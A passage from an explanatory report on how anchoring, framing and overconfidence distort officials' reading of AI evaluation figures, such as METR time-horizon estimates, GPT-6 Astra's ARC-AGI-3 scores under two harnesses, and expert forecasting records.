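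Fanatical Futurist was still presenting the old figure as METR's latest measurement in April, a month after the correction. But Cotra was using the corrected 12 hours two days after the change, and Lee used it in early April. Three articles are too few to show how common the old figure was, and a writer who copies a number from an earlier article hasn't made an estimate that could be anchored. The case illustrates how anchoring could affect a briefing, but there is no evidence that it did.

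Psychologists have shown in other settings that information keeps influencing people after it has been corrected. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, participants read reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said paint and gas cylinders had been stored in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many participants remembered the correction and still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire. They did so less when the correction supplied another cause. In a similar experiment with METR's number, some officials would see only the corrected 12 hours. Others would see 14.5 hours and, a week later, the correction and the reason for it. Both groups would then estimate the horizon.

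Keeping the old figure would do little damage here. Starting a forecast from 14.5 hours rather than 12 brings every later milestone forward by about a quarter of a doubling, or 36 days if horizons double every 131 days. Because the corrected interval is so wide, fixing on exactly 12 hours is a worse mistake than remembering "somewhere between 6 and 98". In the January 2026 note on time horizons, a METR researcher complained that people treat the estimates as precise, and insisted that "we mean those error bars".

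### Ways to weaken the pull

Telling people about anchoring does not reliably prevent it. Timothy Wilson and colleagues (1996) warned participants about the effect in advance, but their estimates still moved toward the numbers they had seen. Changing when a number appears and what people do with it is more promising.

One method is to collect written estimates before anyone sees the headline figure, so that the figure cannot influence them and there is a record of how far each person later moved. This is most useful for a panel of experts who are about to see one another's answers. The Paris experiment suggests that a person's own first estimate may become the anchor, but it cannot show how large this effect is, because every participant gave a first estimate. A reasonable precaution is to have people write down their reasons and ranges as well as a single number, and to have someone else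 combine the first estimates with the new evidence. The method has little to offer a minister with no background in AI, because her first estimate would be a guess or a figure she had read in a newspaper.

The form used to collect estimates can also influence them. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 of its staff whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The table containing the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", and the lowest available answer was "<50% chance". METR thought the wording might anchor staff towards understating what the model could do. It recommended neutral wording and either a "<1%" option or a free choice of percentage. Calling the effect of a stated expectation "anchoring" again stretches the term, because an expectation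 is not a number, but these changes would address both the wording and the numerical options. METR also noted that Anthropic had followed up only with the five people whose first answers implied more risk, which could have pushed the results in one direction. Based on other evidence, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It has not tested whether its recommended changes would alter the answers.

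For readers who only receive a summary, the writer can give the range first, as in "between 5 and 66 hours, with a best estimate of about 12", so that readers don't anchor on a single number before learning how uncertain it is. But the ends of a range can also act as anchors, and this range is lopsided. A reader who takes the midpoint will get about 35 hours, and one who thinks in ratios will get about 18. The summary should therefore include the best estimate and mention that it lies near the lower end. The Paris charts support this method only indirectly, because all three showed the mean and the range together, and none varied the order.

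The best-supported remedy is to ask for reasons why the anchor may be wrong. Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer (2000) asked German car mechanics and dealers to value a used car after hearing someone else's high or low price for it. When participants first had to give reasons against that price, their valuations were much closer together, although the effect did not disappear. This fits the idea that people who hear a number think of reasons to support it, and that thinking of opposing reasons can balance these.

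It is important to ask why an AI figure might be too low as well as why it might be too high. Most of METR's own reservations about the 12-hour estimate, such as errors in the human task times, would lower it, so a reader who heard only those might settle on too low a number. One argument for a higher figure is Cotra's view that AI systems could already manage some extremely well-specified software projects that would take a person more than a hundred hours.

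A correction should likewise give the current figure first and then explain what happened to the old one: "METR's best estimate is about 12 hours. It replaces an earlier estimate of 14.5 hours, which contained a calculation error." Leaving out the 14.5 would avoid repeating it, but readers who had already seen it might think the two figures were rival estimates and reasonably average them.

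## Framing: when equivalent descriptions lead to different judgements

A *framing effect* occurs when people respond differently to two logically equivalent descriptions, meaning that neither could be true while the other was false. Unlike anchoring, it doesn't require a second number, only a different wording of the same result. "The system succeeded in 80 of 100 attempts" and "it failed in 20 of 100" are equivalent if the testers scored every attempt as a success or a failure. If they discarded some attempts for cheating, the second statement no longer follows from the first. A reader who responds differently to descriptions that aren't equivalent may just be responding to different facts.

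### The disease problem

The best-known demonstration is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people in the United States and choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read about lives saved and the other about deaths.

| Wording | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
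| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people saved: 72% chose this | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 that none are: 28% |
| Deaths (155 students) | 400 people die: 22% chose this | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 that all 600 do: 78% |

If 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die, so both groups had the same choice. Yet support for the certain option was 50 percentage points lower when the outcomes were described as deaths, with a 95% margin of error of about 10 points. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

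Tversky and Kahneman explained this reversal by supposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life saved or lost matters less to them than the one before. Suppose, for example, that the felt value of saving a number of lives is its square root, and that losing the same number feels equally bad. Saving 200 people for certain then has a value of 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 has a value of 24.5/3, or 8.2, so people prefer the certain option. When the same options are described as deaths, losing 400 people for certain has a value of −20 and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 has a value of −16.3, so people prefer the gamble.

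Psychologists call this *risky-choice framing*, because people choose between options with different risks. In *attribute framing*, they judge one thing on one scale. For example, people rate beef more highly when it is labelled "75% lean" than when it is labelled "25% fat". A sentence about a test score is usually an attribute frame. A minister would face a risky-choice frame if one safeguard was certain to prevent two of six expected incidents and another had a one-third chance of preventing all six.

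### What a choice of words tells the reader

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, objected that people can rationally respond differently to logically equivalent descriptions, because a speaker's choice of words can carry information. For example, a doctor may mention a treatment's death rate because it is unusually high. Two descriptions are *information equivalent* only if the listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them.

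The argument follows from Bayes' rule. Let C be some background fact, such as "this failure rate is worse than usual", and let "A" and "B" be the two wordings:

if P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C), then P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")

If speakers choose "A" over "B" more often when C is true than when it is false, hearing "A" makes C more likely. A later chapter by Sher and McKenzie, *Framing effects and rationality*, describes an experiment in which people rolled a die with black and white sides six times and reported the result. When black came up three times, 83% of those whose die had one black side described the result in terms of black, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. Someone who thought the two dice equally likely and heard "black came up three times out of six" should therefore put the chance that black was the rare colour at 0.83/(0.83 + 0.36), or 70%. If the speaker had mentioned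 white instead, the chance would be 21%.

Listeners notice such choices without prompting. Sher and McKenzie gave people one full cup and one empty cup, and asked them to pour water between the two and set down either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". People who were asked for a half-empty cup more often chose the one that had started full. Speakers also signal approval through their choice of words. When people described a fictional research team to a manager, they were more likely to mention its success rate if the team was impressive than if it was incompetent, although the team's record was the same in both cases.

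Another research group found a similar link between framing and inference in sentences such as "girls are just as good as boys at math", which can suggest that boys set the standard (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *How syntax promotes stereotypes*). Readers who were better at working out what such sentences imply were more likely to accept the implication. This supports the general mechanism, but the experiments did not use numbers.

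The objection that a writer's choice of wording carries information is strongest for attribute frames. It justifies the direction of a reader's response, but not necessarily its size. A reader may reasonably worry a little more on reading "fails in 20% of attempts" than "succeeds in 80% of attempts", but the difference is an error if it is larger than the choice of wording warrants. If the reader knows that a coin toss or a compulsory template determined the wording, any response to the wording is an error.

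Framing effects in risky choices are harder to defend in this way. Both options in the disease problem have the same frame, so the wording would have to carry information that favoured one of them. Sher and McKenzie wrote in their chapter that they did not know whether it did, though they had preliminary evidence from people who read full descriptions of the programmes and then worded the options themselves. Of those who preferred the certain option, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. But most people described the gamble in terms of both lives and deaths, which the original problem does not do. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues still considered the point unproven in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (2025).

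Their paper defends risky-choice framing effects separately. People may have no settled view on how to weigh saving some lives for certain against a chance of saving everyone, in which case neither answer is wrong. A minister swayed by the framing may therefore not be irrational, but whoever drafted the options has largely made the decision.

Some inconsistent choices are errors even on this view. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the risky gain and the sure loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so are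 $10 better whether the person wins or loses. When 86 other people saw the two combined gambles, all of them chose the better one. McKenzie and colleagues accept that combinations of choices can be wrong in this way, but doubt that it happens much outside laboratories.

### Frames and different facts in AI results

To tell whether two descriptions of an AI result are frames, one can ask whether either could be true while the other was false.

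| Pair of descriptions | Could one be true and the other false? | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in 80% of attempts / fails in 20% | No, if every attempt counts as one or the other | Frames |
| Doubles every 131 days / grows 6.9-fold a year | No, if growth is steady | Frames |
| 50% time horizon of 12 hours / 80% time horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes | Yes | Different quantities |
| GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% / 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | Yes | Results under different conditions |

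A doubling time of D days is the same as growth by a factor of 2^(365/D) a year, but the two forms can give different impressions when people compare trends. METR's three doubling times of 197, 131 and 89 days fall by about a third at each step, which looks like an even change. The equivalent yearly factors are 3.6, 6.9 and 17, which look like a sharp acceleration. Researchers could test which form gives officials a more accurate sense of the speed by asking them to predict a later value from one form or the other.

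The 50% and 80% horizons describe different levels of reliability, so a writer can quote the 50% figure of 12 hours to alarm readers or the 80% figure of 70 minutes to reassure them. Both figures are true, but readers who see only one have incomplete information.

The same is true of GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. OpenAI released the model in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two *harnesses*. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

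| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort, but the gap is still 36 points when both runs use maximum effort. The Standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, so an official comparing Astra with its rivals needs the 62.7%. An official who wants to know what people could do with Astra should pay more attention to the 99.9%, because outside developers can use the same features.

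Quoting only the score that suits an argument is selective reporting, and it can mislead even a reader who is unaffected by framing. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes widespread comparisons, including in TNW's own coverage, of Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol had used the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, an eightfold improvement rather than a thirteenfold one. The older model could also have gained from a better harness, since OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol improved greatly when it retained its reasoning and condensed its conversations.

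### Why "hours" misleads

The phrase "an AI with a 12-hour time horizon" can be misread as meaning that the AI can work alone for 12 hours, just as a 12-hour battery lasts for 12 hours. METR's January 2026 note corrected this misreading by defining the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a system can replace with a 50% success rate. A system with a 12-hour horizon might therefore take 3 hours, or 3 minutes, to finish a task that takes a person 12 hours.

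METR warns in its note against assuming that people can hand over any task shorter than the horizon, because some tasks are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work that people can automate. Even if a system needs help half as often, its remaining failures will probably be more complex and take longer to fix. An official might reasonably ask for the horizon at 99% reliability instead, but METR says measuring it would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones.

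Readers may also mistake hours for a universal measure of difficulty. *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, a critical essay, notes that Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, and questions whether this makes Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. Even for one system, the hours apply only to a particular type of task. METR's note puts the horizon of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, at only about 2 minutes for making coffee in the real world.

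Writers can avoid much of this confusion by making clear that the hours refer to how long a person would take, as in "METR estimates that the model would complete about half of the self-contained software tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours." This is longer than "a 12-hour time horizon", but a reader with one minute is less likely to misunderstand it.

### Remedies for framing

The simplest remedy is to give both frames together, as in "succeeds in 80% of attempts and fails in 20%". Anton Kühberger tried something similar with the disease problem in 1995. According to McKenzie and colleagues, the framing effect disappeared when he described the certain option in full, for example as saving 200 people and not saving 400. The full description may also have removed an ambiguity, because some readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200".

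Giving the two frames one after the other seems to work less well. McKenzie and colleagues report unpublished experiments in which each participant saw both. For a slightly modified disease problem, 71% chose the certain option when they read about lives saved and 55% when they read about deaths. This gap is smaller than in 1981, but the analysis included only the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension question. In another experiment, 45% of participants gave different ratings to beef that was "85% lean" and beef that was "15% fat". When they then saw the descriptions side by side and learned they were equivalent, only 15% of all participants changed a rating. Some may have thought the wording conveyed information, as the researchers argue. A summary should therefore put both frames in the same sentence, which adds only a few words.

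Stating what is normal also helps, because readers then don't have to guess it from the wording. In experiments by Lim Leong and colleagues (2017), people valued a basketball player more highly when they read that he "made 40% of shots" than when they read that he "missed 60%". The effect was much smaller among people who knew the sport well and so probably knew what a typical player scores. These people were as susceptible as everyone else to the framing of a medical treatment, so they were not resistant to framing in general. Writers can show what is normal for an AI result by adding a comparison, such as "It fails in 20% of attempts, compared with 35% for the previous model."

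Counts out of 100 are a less reliable remedy, because they can also frame the judgement. Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor (2000) asked clinicians whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. 41% refused when they read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, compared with 21% when they read that such patients had a 20% chance of doing so. Perhaps the count made it easier to picture violent individuals. Counts are still useful because the writer has to say what is being counted. "80%" could mean "succeeds in 80 out of 100 attempts" or "solves 80 out of 100 tasks", which are different claims.

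A fixed reporting format prevents the writer from choosing whichever frame or test condition looks best. Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch (2009) tested a standard table of a drug's benefits and side effects as a replacement for the small print in advertisements. Of the people who saw the table, 68% chose the more effective of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of those who saw the usual text. The table also contained numbers that the usual text lacked, so the trial does not show how much of the improvement came from the format. ARC Prize now follows a similar rule for AI results, reporting labelled scores from both harnesses. This makes it easier to compare scores from the same harness, as long as people who quote the scores also copy the labels.

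## Overconfidence: ranges that are too narrow and readers who ignore their width

A well-worded summary can still mislead if its range is too narrow or if readers ignore how wide it is. Giving too narrow a range is one of several errors called overconfidence, and evidence of one is not evidence of the others.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, use a ten-question quiz to illustrate three kinds of overconfidence. *Overestimation* is thinking one did better than one actually did, like a student who believes he got five answers right when he got three. *Overplacement* is wrongly believing one did better than other people, like a student who thinks she had the top score in her class when half the students beat her. *Overprecision* is being too sure that a belief is accurate. If 100 students are each at least 90% sure they scored below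 5, but 20 of them scored above 5, the group was overprecise.

The same person can be overconfident in one way and underconfident in another. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores but rank themselves below others. In an experiment that Moore and Healy describe, students gave themselves an average chance of only 6% of beating a fellow student in a quiz about the plants of the Amazon. This pattern needn't involve bad reasoning. Suppose everyone expected to score 5 and everyone scored 2. A student has some idea that she did badly, so she might guess 3 for herself. She knows less about how the others did, so her guess for them stays closer to 5.

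Overprecision is more persistent than the other kinds of overconfidence. Some ways of asking for a range reduce it, but Moore and Healy found none that made people's ranges too wide. It also does the most harm in a forecast, because readers have only the width of the range to judge how wrong the central estimate might be.

### Counting hits

A 90% range should have a 90% chance of containing the true value. A single miss does not show that a range was too narrow, because even well-calibrated 90% ranges miss one time in ten. Psychologists therefore collect many ranges, for quantities such as the length of the Nile, and count how many contain the right answer. In the studies that Moore and Healy review, 90% ranges contained it less than half the time. Soll, Palley and colleagues report a similar figure in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, and conclude that people know there are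 gaps in their knowledge but do not know how to account for them in their estimates.

Chance limits what a short record can show. If n ranges are sound and independent, the probability of exactly h hits is

P(h) = C(n, h) × 0.9^h × 0.1^(n − h)

where C(n, h) is the number of ways to choose h of the n ranges. With ten ranges, the chance of seven hits or fewer is about 7%, so seven out of ten is weak evidence of overprecision. A good score is weak evidence too. A forecaster whose 90% ranges really contain the truth only 70% of the time will still get eight or more hits out of ten 38% of the time. More ranges help a great deal: 35 hits out of 50 is also 70%, but sound ranges would do that badly less than once in 10,000 such records.

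These figures assume independent misses, but ten forecasts that all depend on one trend in AI progress may all miss together.

A forecaster can also cheat a hit-rate test by giving nine ranges too wide to miss and one absurd one. Statisticians have a score that removes this temptation. For a 90% range it is

interval score = width + 20 × distance by which the truth falls outside

and a lower score is better. Raising the top of the range by one unit always adds 1 to the width, but saves 20 if the truth lies beyond it. That is worth doing only while the chance of a higher result exceeds 1 in 20. A forecaster therefore does best by leaving a 5% chance above the range and a 5% chance below it, which is what an honest central 90% range does.

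### What two minutes of training changed

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) presents the largest public collection of probability judgements by security officials. Between 2015 and 2023, 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners took surveys at four military education programmes. Nearly three-quarters were serving officers and the rest were civilians. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, giving 63,130 judgements. Most statements concerned present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. A smaller number were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

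Statements that officials rated 90% likely were true only about 57% of the time, and those they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. When officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Overconfidence was similar between men and women and between soldiers and civilians. It was greater for forecasts than for facts, although the forecasting questions may have been harder.

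Friedman measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 75% to a true statement scores (1 − 0.75)², or 0.0625, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68% of them scored worse than 0.25.

The officials had some relevant knowledge, because the statements they thought more likely were true more often. But their overconfidence hurt their scores more than their knowledge helped. If statements rated 90% are true 57% of the time, their average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81, or 0.354. Rating the same statements at 57% would give 0.245. Friedman calculated that 96% of the officials would have improved their scores by being less certain of every answer.

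Friedman also tested a remedy. Before answering, 689 randomly selected officials spent an average of two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident, with a chart as evidence, and that almost all of them would have done better with less certainty. Their Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the 643 officials who did not read this, and Friedman attributed 91% of the improvement to lower certainty. Most of the problem remained, since answering 50% to every question would still have beaten the trained group's average. Each official took only one survey, so the study cannot show whether the improvement lasted.

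The 33-point gap between 90% and 57% is a poor guide to how much to discount an expert's confidence elsewhere. Moore and Healy note that people tend to overrate their answers to hard questions and underrate their answers to easy ones, so the gap depends on which questions a researcher picks. Friedman's participants also answered quickly and alone. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by a division of Canada's intelligence secretariat and found that the analysts had been too cautious. Friedman advises officials to treat a judgement of 90% as closer to 60%. That discount may suit a minister's first impression of an AI system, but it could reduce the accuracy of a forecast that several analysts have already checked.

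Friedman's survey also asked about single statements, not ranges. Moore and Healy point out that someone who is too sure of one answer is both overestimating her performance and being too precise, so this format cannot separate the two errors. Friedman's results make it more likely that officials give ranges that are too narrow, but they do not measure this directly.

The survey did reveal another bias, toward overestimating the chance that a statement is true. Friedman asked some officials the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others the chance of the reverse. The two groups' average answers should add up to about 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%, perhaps because people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false. A panel asked only for the chance that a model *can* carry out a dangerous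 task might therefore give too high a figure. Asking half the panel for the chance that the model *cannot* would reveal this bias.

### How far the width should move a reader

A sound range is no help to a reader who ignores it. As in the earlier example of the official's climate estimate, someone with a prior belief should move towards new evidence by a fraction k of the distance between them, where

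k = prior variance / (prior variance + evidence variance)

*Variance neglect* is giving too little weight to differences in how precise evidence is. Suppose an official expects a school programme to raise enrolment by 2 percentage points, with a variance of 4, and a study finds 5 points. If the study's variance is 1, its result should get a weight of 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, and she should move her estimate to 4.4 points. If the study's variance is 16, the weight should be 4/(4 + 16), or 0.2, and she should move to 2.6. An official who used weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would move to 3.8 and 3.2, reacting too little to the precise study and too much to the noisy one.

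The same method works for METR's results if one counts in doublings. Suppose an adviser believes a model's time horizon is 6 hours, with a standard deviation of half a doubling, and then reads METR's estimate of 12 hours. METR's interval, from 5 to 66 hours, spans 3.7 doublings, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.95 doublings if one ignores its lopsidedness. The weight on METR's estimate is therefore 0.25/(0.25 + 0.9), or about 0.22, and she should move only to 7 hours. If the interval had run from 9 to 16 hours, the weight would have been 0.85 and she should have moved to nearly 11. If she reads a summary that gives only "12 hours", she can't tell these two cases apart.

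Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested how officials use the width of a range. They recruited 400 people through World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops, by video call and at the banks' headquarters. About a fifth were policymakers, mostly programme officers and middle-ranking ministry staff, and the rest were researchers or practitioners such as aid agency staff. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a cash-transfer or school-meals programme on enrolment. They then saw two invented study results, randomly shown with narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none, and gave their probabilities again.

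Policymakers expected larger effects than researchers did and were surer of them, although they said they knew less about such programmes. But Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in how the groups misused new evidence. All three groups tended to change their views more when results were better than expected, and to treat the evidence as more precise than it was. The sample included only about 84 policymakers, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. Still, it gives no evidence that the researchers who write summaries avoid these errors.

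Vivalt and Coville simulated the combined effect of these errors on a typical participant who reads six studies of a programme. Her final 95% interval would be 2.2 percentage points wide, 31% narrower than the 3.2 points of a perfect reasoner with the same starting belief. If the perfect reasoner's belief is bell-shaped and the wider interval contains the truth 95% of the time, an interval 31% narrower around the same centre would contain it about 82% of the time. The participant's central estimate would also be too high, at 4.5 points instead of 4.1, which lowers the figure to about 77%. A reader can therefore end up with too narrow a range even when every study reported its uncertainty correctly.

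The direct evidence that people neglect the width is weaker than the 31% suggests. Compared with participants who saw narrow intervals, those who saw wide ones moved more than they should have, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of three analyses. The answers were also noisy, with only 55% of the measured weights between 0 and 1, so many people moved away from the evidence or overshot it. In another part of the study, participants divided real money between programmes, and wide intervals reduced the share for cash transfers by 8.4 percentage points from an average of about 36%. People noticed the width in that task, though they may not have reacted to it enough.

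In a follow-up experiment, Vivalt and Coville described the precision of study results either as a confidence interval or as the equivalent sample size. Online workers could spend tokens to buy these results before guessing a programme's effect, and a good guess earned a bonus.

| How the worker learned the precision | Price for the most precise result | Price for the least precise result | Difference |
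|---|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval | 22.4 tokens | 17.4 tokens | 5.0 |
| Sample size | 25.9 tokens | 14.6 tokens | 11.3 |
| What a perfect reasoner would pay | 39.8 tokens | 4.9 tokens | 34.9 |

Showing sample sizes more than doubled workers' response to precision, but the response was still only about a third of what it should have been. Workers also paid more for a 99% interval than for a 95% interval that conveyed the same information, which suggests that many didn't understand what the percentages meant. None of the workers were policymakers, and about 90% of recruits failed the screening questions, so the test is worth repeating with officials.

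The equivalent for an AI result would be to say how many tasks an estimate depends on, as in "the suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long". But a count makes the estimate look too precise when tasks come in related groups, like DROP's many questions about each passage, so it is best given alongside the interval.

### Whether narrow ranges are a mistake

People would have to make their instinctive ranges 5 to 17 times wider to be right 90% of the time, according to estimates cited by the philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern. They suggest that people give narrow ranges because answers in ordinary conversation have to be informative as well as accurate. If a colleague asks when a report will be ready, "between tomorrow and next spring" is more likely to be right than "Thursday or Friday", but it is useless for planning. On this view, someone asked for a 90% range gives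 a useful guess instead, and her range may be too narrow even if her beliefs are sound.

The trade-off between accuracy and informativeness explains some otherwise puzzling results. People give ranges of much the same width whether researchers ask for 75% or 99% certainty. In an experiment that Dorst and Mandelkern cite, people gave ten 90% ranges and then estimated, on average, that only six of them were right. When Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman asked for 80% ranges, the ranges contained the truth 39% of the time if people stated a whole range, and 57% if they gave the lower and upper ends separately. A narrow range is more informative than a wide one, but a single end point of 60 million is no more informative than one of 50 million. Asking for the ends separately therefore removes the reason to sacrifice accuracy.

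The separate questions closed only 18 points of the 41-point gap, however, leaving more than half of the overprecision unexplained. The theory also does not easily explain the overconfidence of Friedman's officials. They rated the chance that a statement was true, and by Dorst and Mandelkern's reasoning, "90%" is no more informative an answer to that question than "60%". The officials therefore had nothing to gain from exaggerating and should have been well calibrated, unless the questions were unusually hard.

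The training result is less decisive because it has two possible explanations. Two minutes of reading made the officials more accurate and moved their estimates closer to 50%, from an average of 28 percentage points away to 23. The reading may have corrected mistaken beliefs, or it may have prompted officials with sound beliefs to take the question more literally. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by randomly assigning officials to give either whole ranges or each end separately for the same quantities, with and without the training. If ranges were too narrow only because officials felt a need to be informative, training would make little difference to those who gave the ends separately.

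A forecaster who narrows her range to be helpful needs a better question, while one who is too sure needs feedback on her past errors. Asking for the top and bottom of the range separately and reporting past hit rates would address both problems with little extra effort. But it would be unwise to label a forecaster as overprecise in general. Li (2024) found that whether people are consistently overprecise across tasks may depend on how researchers ask, so a poor record with one kind of question may not carry over to another. Whatever the cause, a minister who takes a "90%" range literally will prepare for too few outcomes.

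### One missed forecast and a longer record

When LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, was released in June 2025, the leading models solved none of its hard problems without external tools, according to PPC Land's *New benchmark reveals AI coding limitations despite industry claims*. In a survey that November and December, the median expert on the LEAP panel expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the set of problems from the third quarter of 2025. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

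That is probably right, but the miss is smaller than it looks, because the set had only 15 hard problems, according to a reader's comment on the post. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the four models that led when the survey opened had solved one each. Each problem counts for 6.7 percentage points, so a forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems. A system with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. The forecast was also for the best score by any model, and taking the best of several scores favors lucky runs. The same reader noted that the four earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so the best existing systems could together already do more than any single score showed.

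Even a clear miss would not show overprecision, because the 14% is a median, and a forecaster with sound beliefs expects the result to exceed her median half the time. Judging overprecision requires knowing how much probability she gave to higher scores. Suppose two forecasters both had a median of 14%. One with a 90% range of 5% to 20% would have missed the result by 13 points, for an interval score of 15 + 20 × 13, or 275 (lower is better). One with a 90% range of 5% to 40% would have included the result and scored 35, the width of the range.

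The forecaster who missed may have extended the wrong trend. Benchmark scores often rise slowly while most problems are out of reach, then quickly, then slowly again as few problems remain. Someone who extends the slow early stretch will forecast too low a score, and her range will be too narrow if it reflects only the scatter around her line. A perfect reasoner could have started from the same line, since the data gave little warning of a jump, but she would have widened her range in case the line was wrong. One miss can't show whether the forecaster did this, because even a sound 90% range misses 10% of the time.

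A long record of forecasts can show whether the ranges are too narrow, particularly if it notes whether each miss was above or below the range. Sound 90% ranges should miss about equally often in each direction. The table gives invented records of 50 forecasts.

| Results below the range | Results inside | Results above the range | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45 | 2 | The ranges are sound |
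| 10 | 31 | 9 | Overprecision |
| 0 | 31 | 19 | A trend that is too slow, with too little allowance for error in it |

For the forecasts in the last row, wider ranges would raise the hit rate, but correcting the trend would help more. The questions would also need to cover different subjects and years, because a single jump in capability could cause all 19 misses.

Published records of AI forecasts do not yet show whether forecasters' ranges are wide enough. Epoch AI's *How Well Did Forecasters Predict 2025 AI Progress?* compares the median answers of 421 forecasters with what happened, which shows the direction of their errors but not whether the outcomes fell within their ranges. The forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and the result was 40.7%. They were too low on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench (62% against 82%) and too high on SWE-bench Verified (88%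 against 80.9%). Their errors were larger outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. Most of the forecasters had joined through a newsletter and social media, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, yet they did not consistently overestimate progress.

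A 2022 tournament on risks to humanity, with 169 experts and superforecasters, provides a longer record. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds the two groups about equally accurate. If a forecaster gave well-calibrated, independent 90% ranges for 38 questions, there would be only a 3% chance that 30 or fewer contained the true answer. Thirty-eight questions are therefore enough to detect ranges that are much too narrow, provided that the organisers ask for ranges and the questions do not all depend on the same trend.

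LEAP already collects ranges that could be scored this way. In the survey that included the coding question, the median expert gave a 25% chance that leading AI companies would be worth $13 million or less per employee in 2026, and a 25% chance that they would be worth $21 million or more. That makes $13–21 million a 50% range, and about half of such ranges should contain the result. The test has to use each forecaster's own ranges, because a panel's median range isn't any one person's forecast. With enough resolved questions, a briefing could include a forecaster's hit rate beside her new range, as in "26 of her last 40 ranges contained the result, although she gave each a 90% chance".

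## Stating how likely something is and how good the evidence is

Knowing how often a forecaster's past ranges contained the actual outcome helps a minister decide how far to trust the next one, but many AI forecasts come from people with no record on similar questions. A "60% chance" may be based on a long record or be little more than a guess, and the two cases call for different actions.

Suppose an official will adopt an AI tool only if it handles more than half of cases correctly. Supplier A's 60% comes from 100 earlier cases, 60 of them successes. Supplier B's 60% is a guess, which the official treats as worth five cases, three of them successes. If she tries each tool on three new cases and both tools fail every time, her estimates become

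A: 60/(100 + 3) = 58%  B: 3/(5 + 3) = 38%

She may as well decide about tool A now, because three trials cannot change her mind about it. They could change her mind about tool B, so if the trials are cheap, she should run them before deciding. The 60% expresses direct uncertainty, but she also needs to know the indirect uncertainty, which is about the quality of the evidence behind the number.

### Kent's odds table

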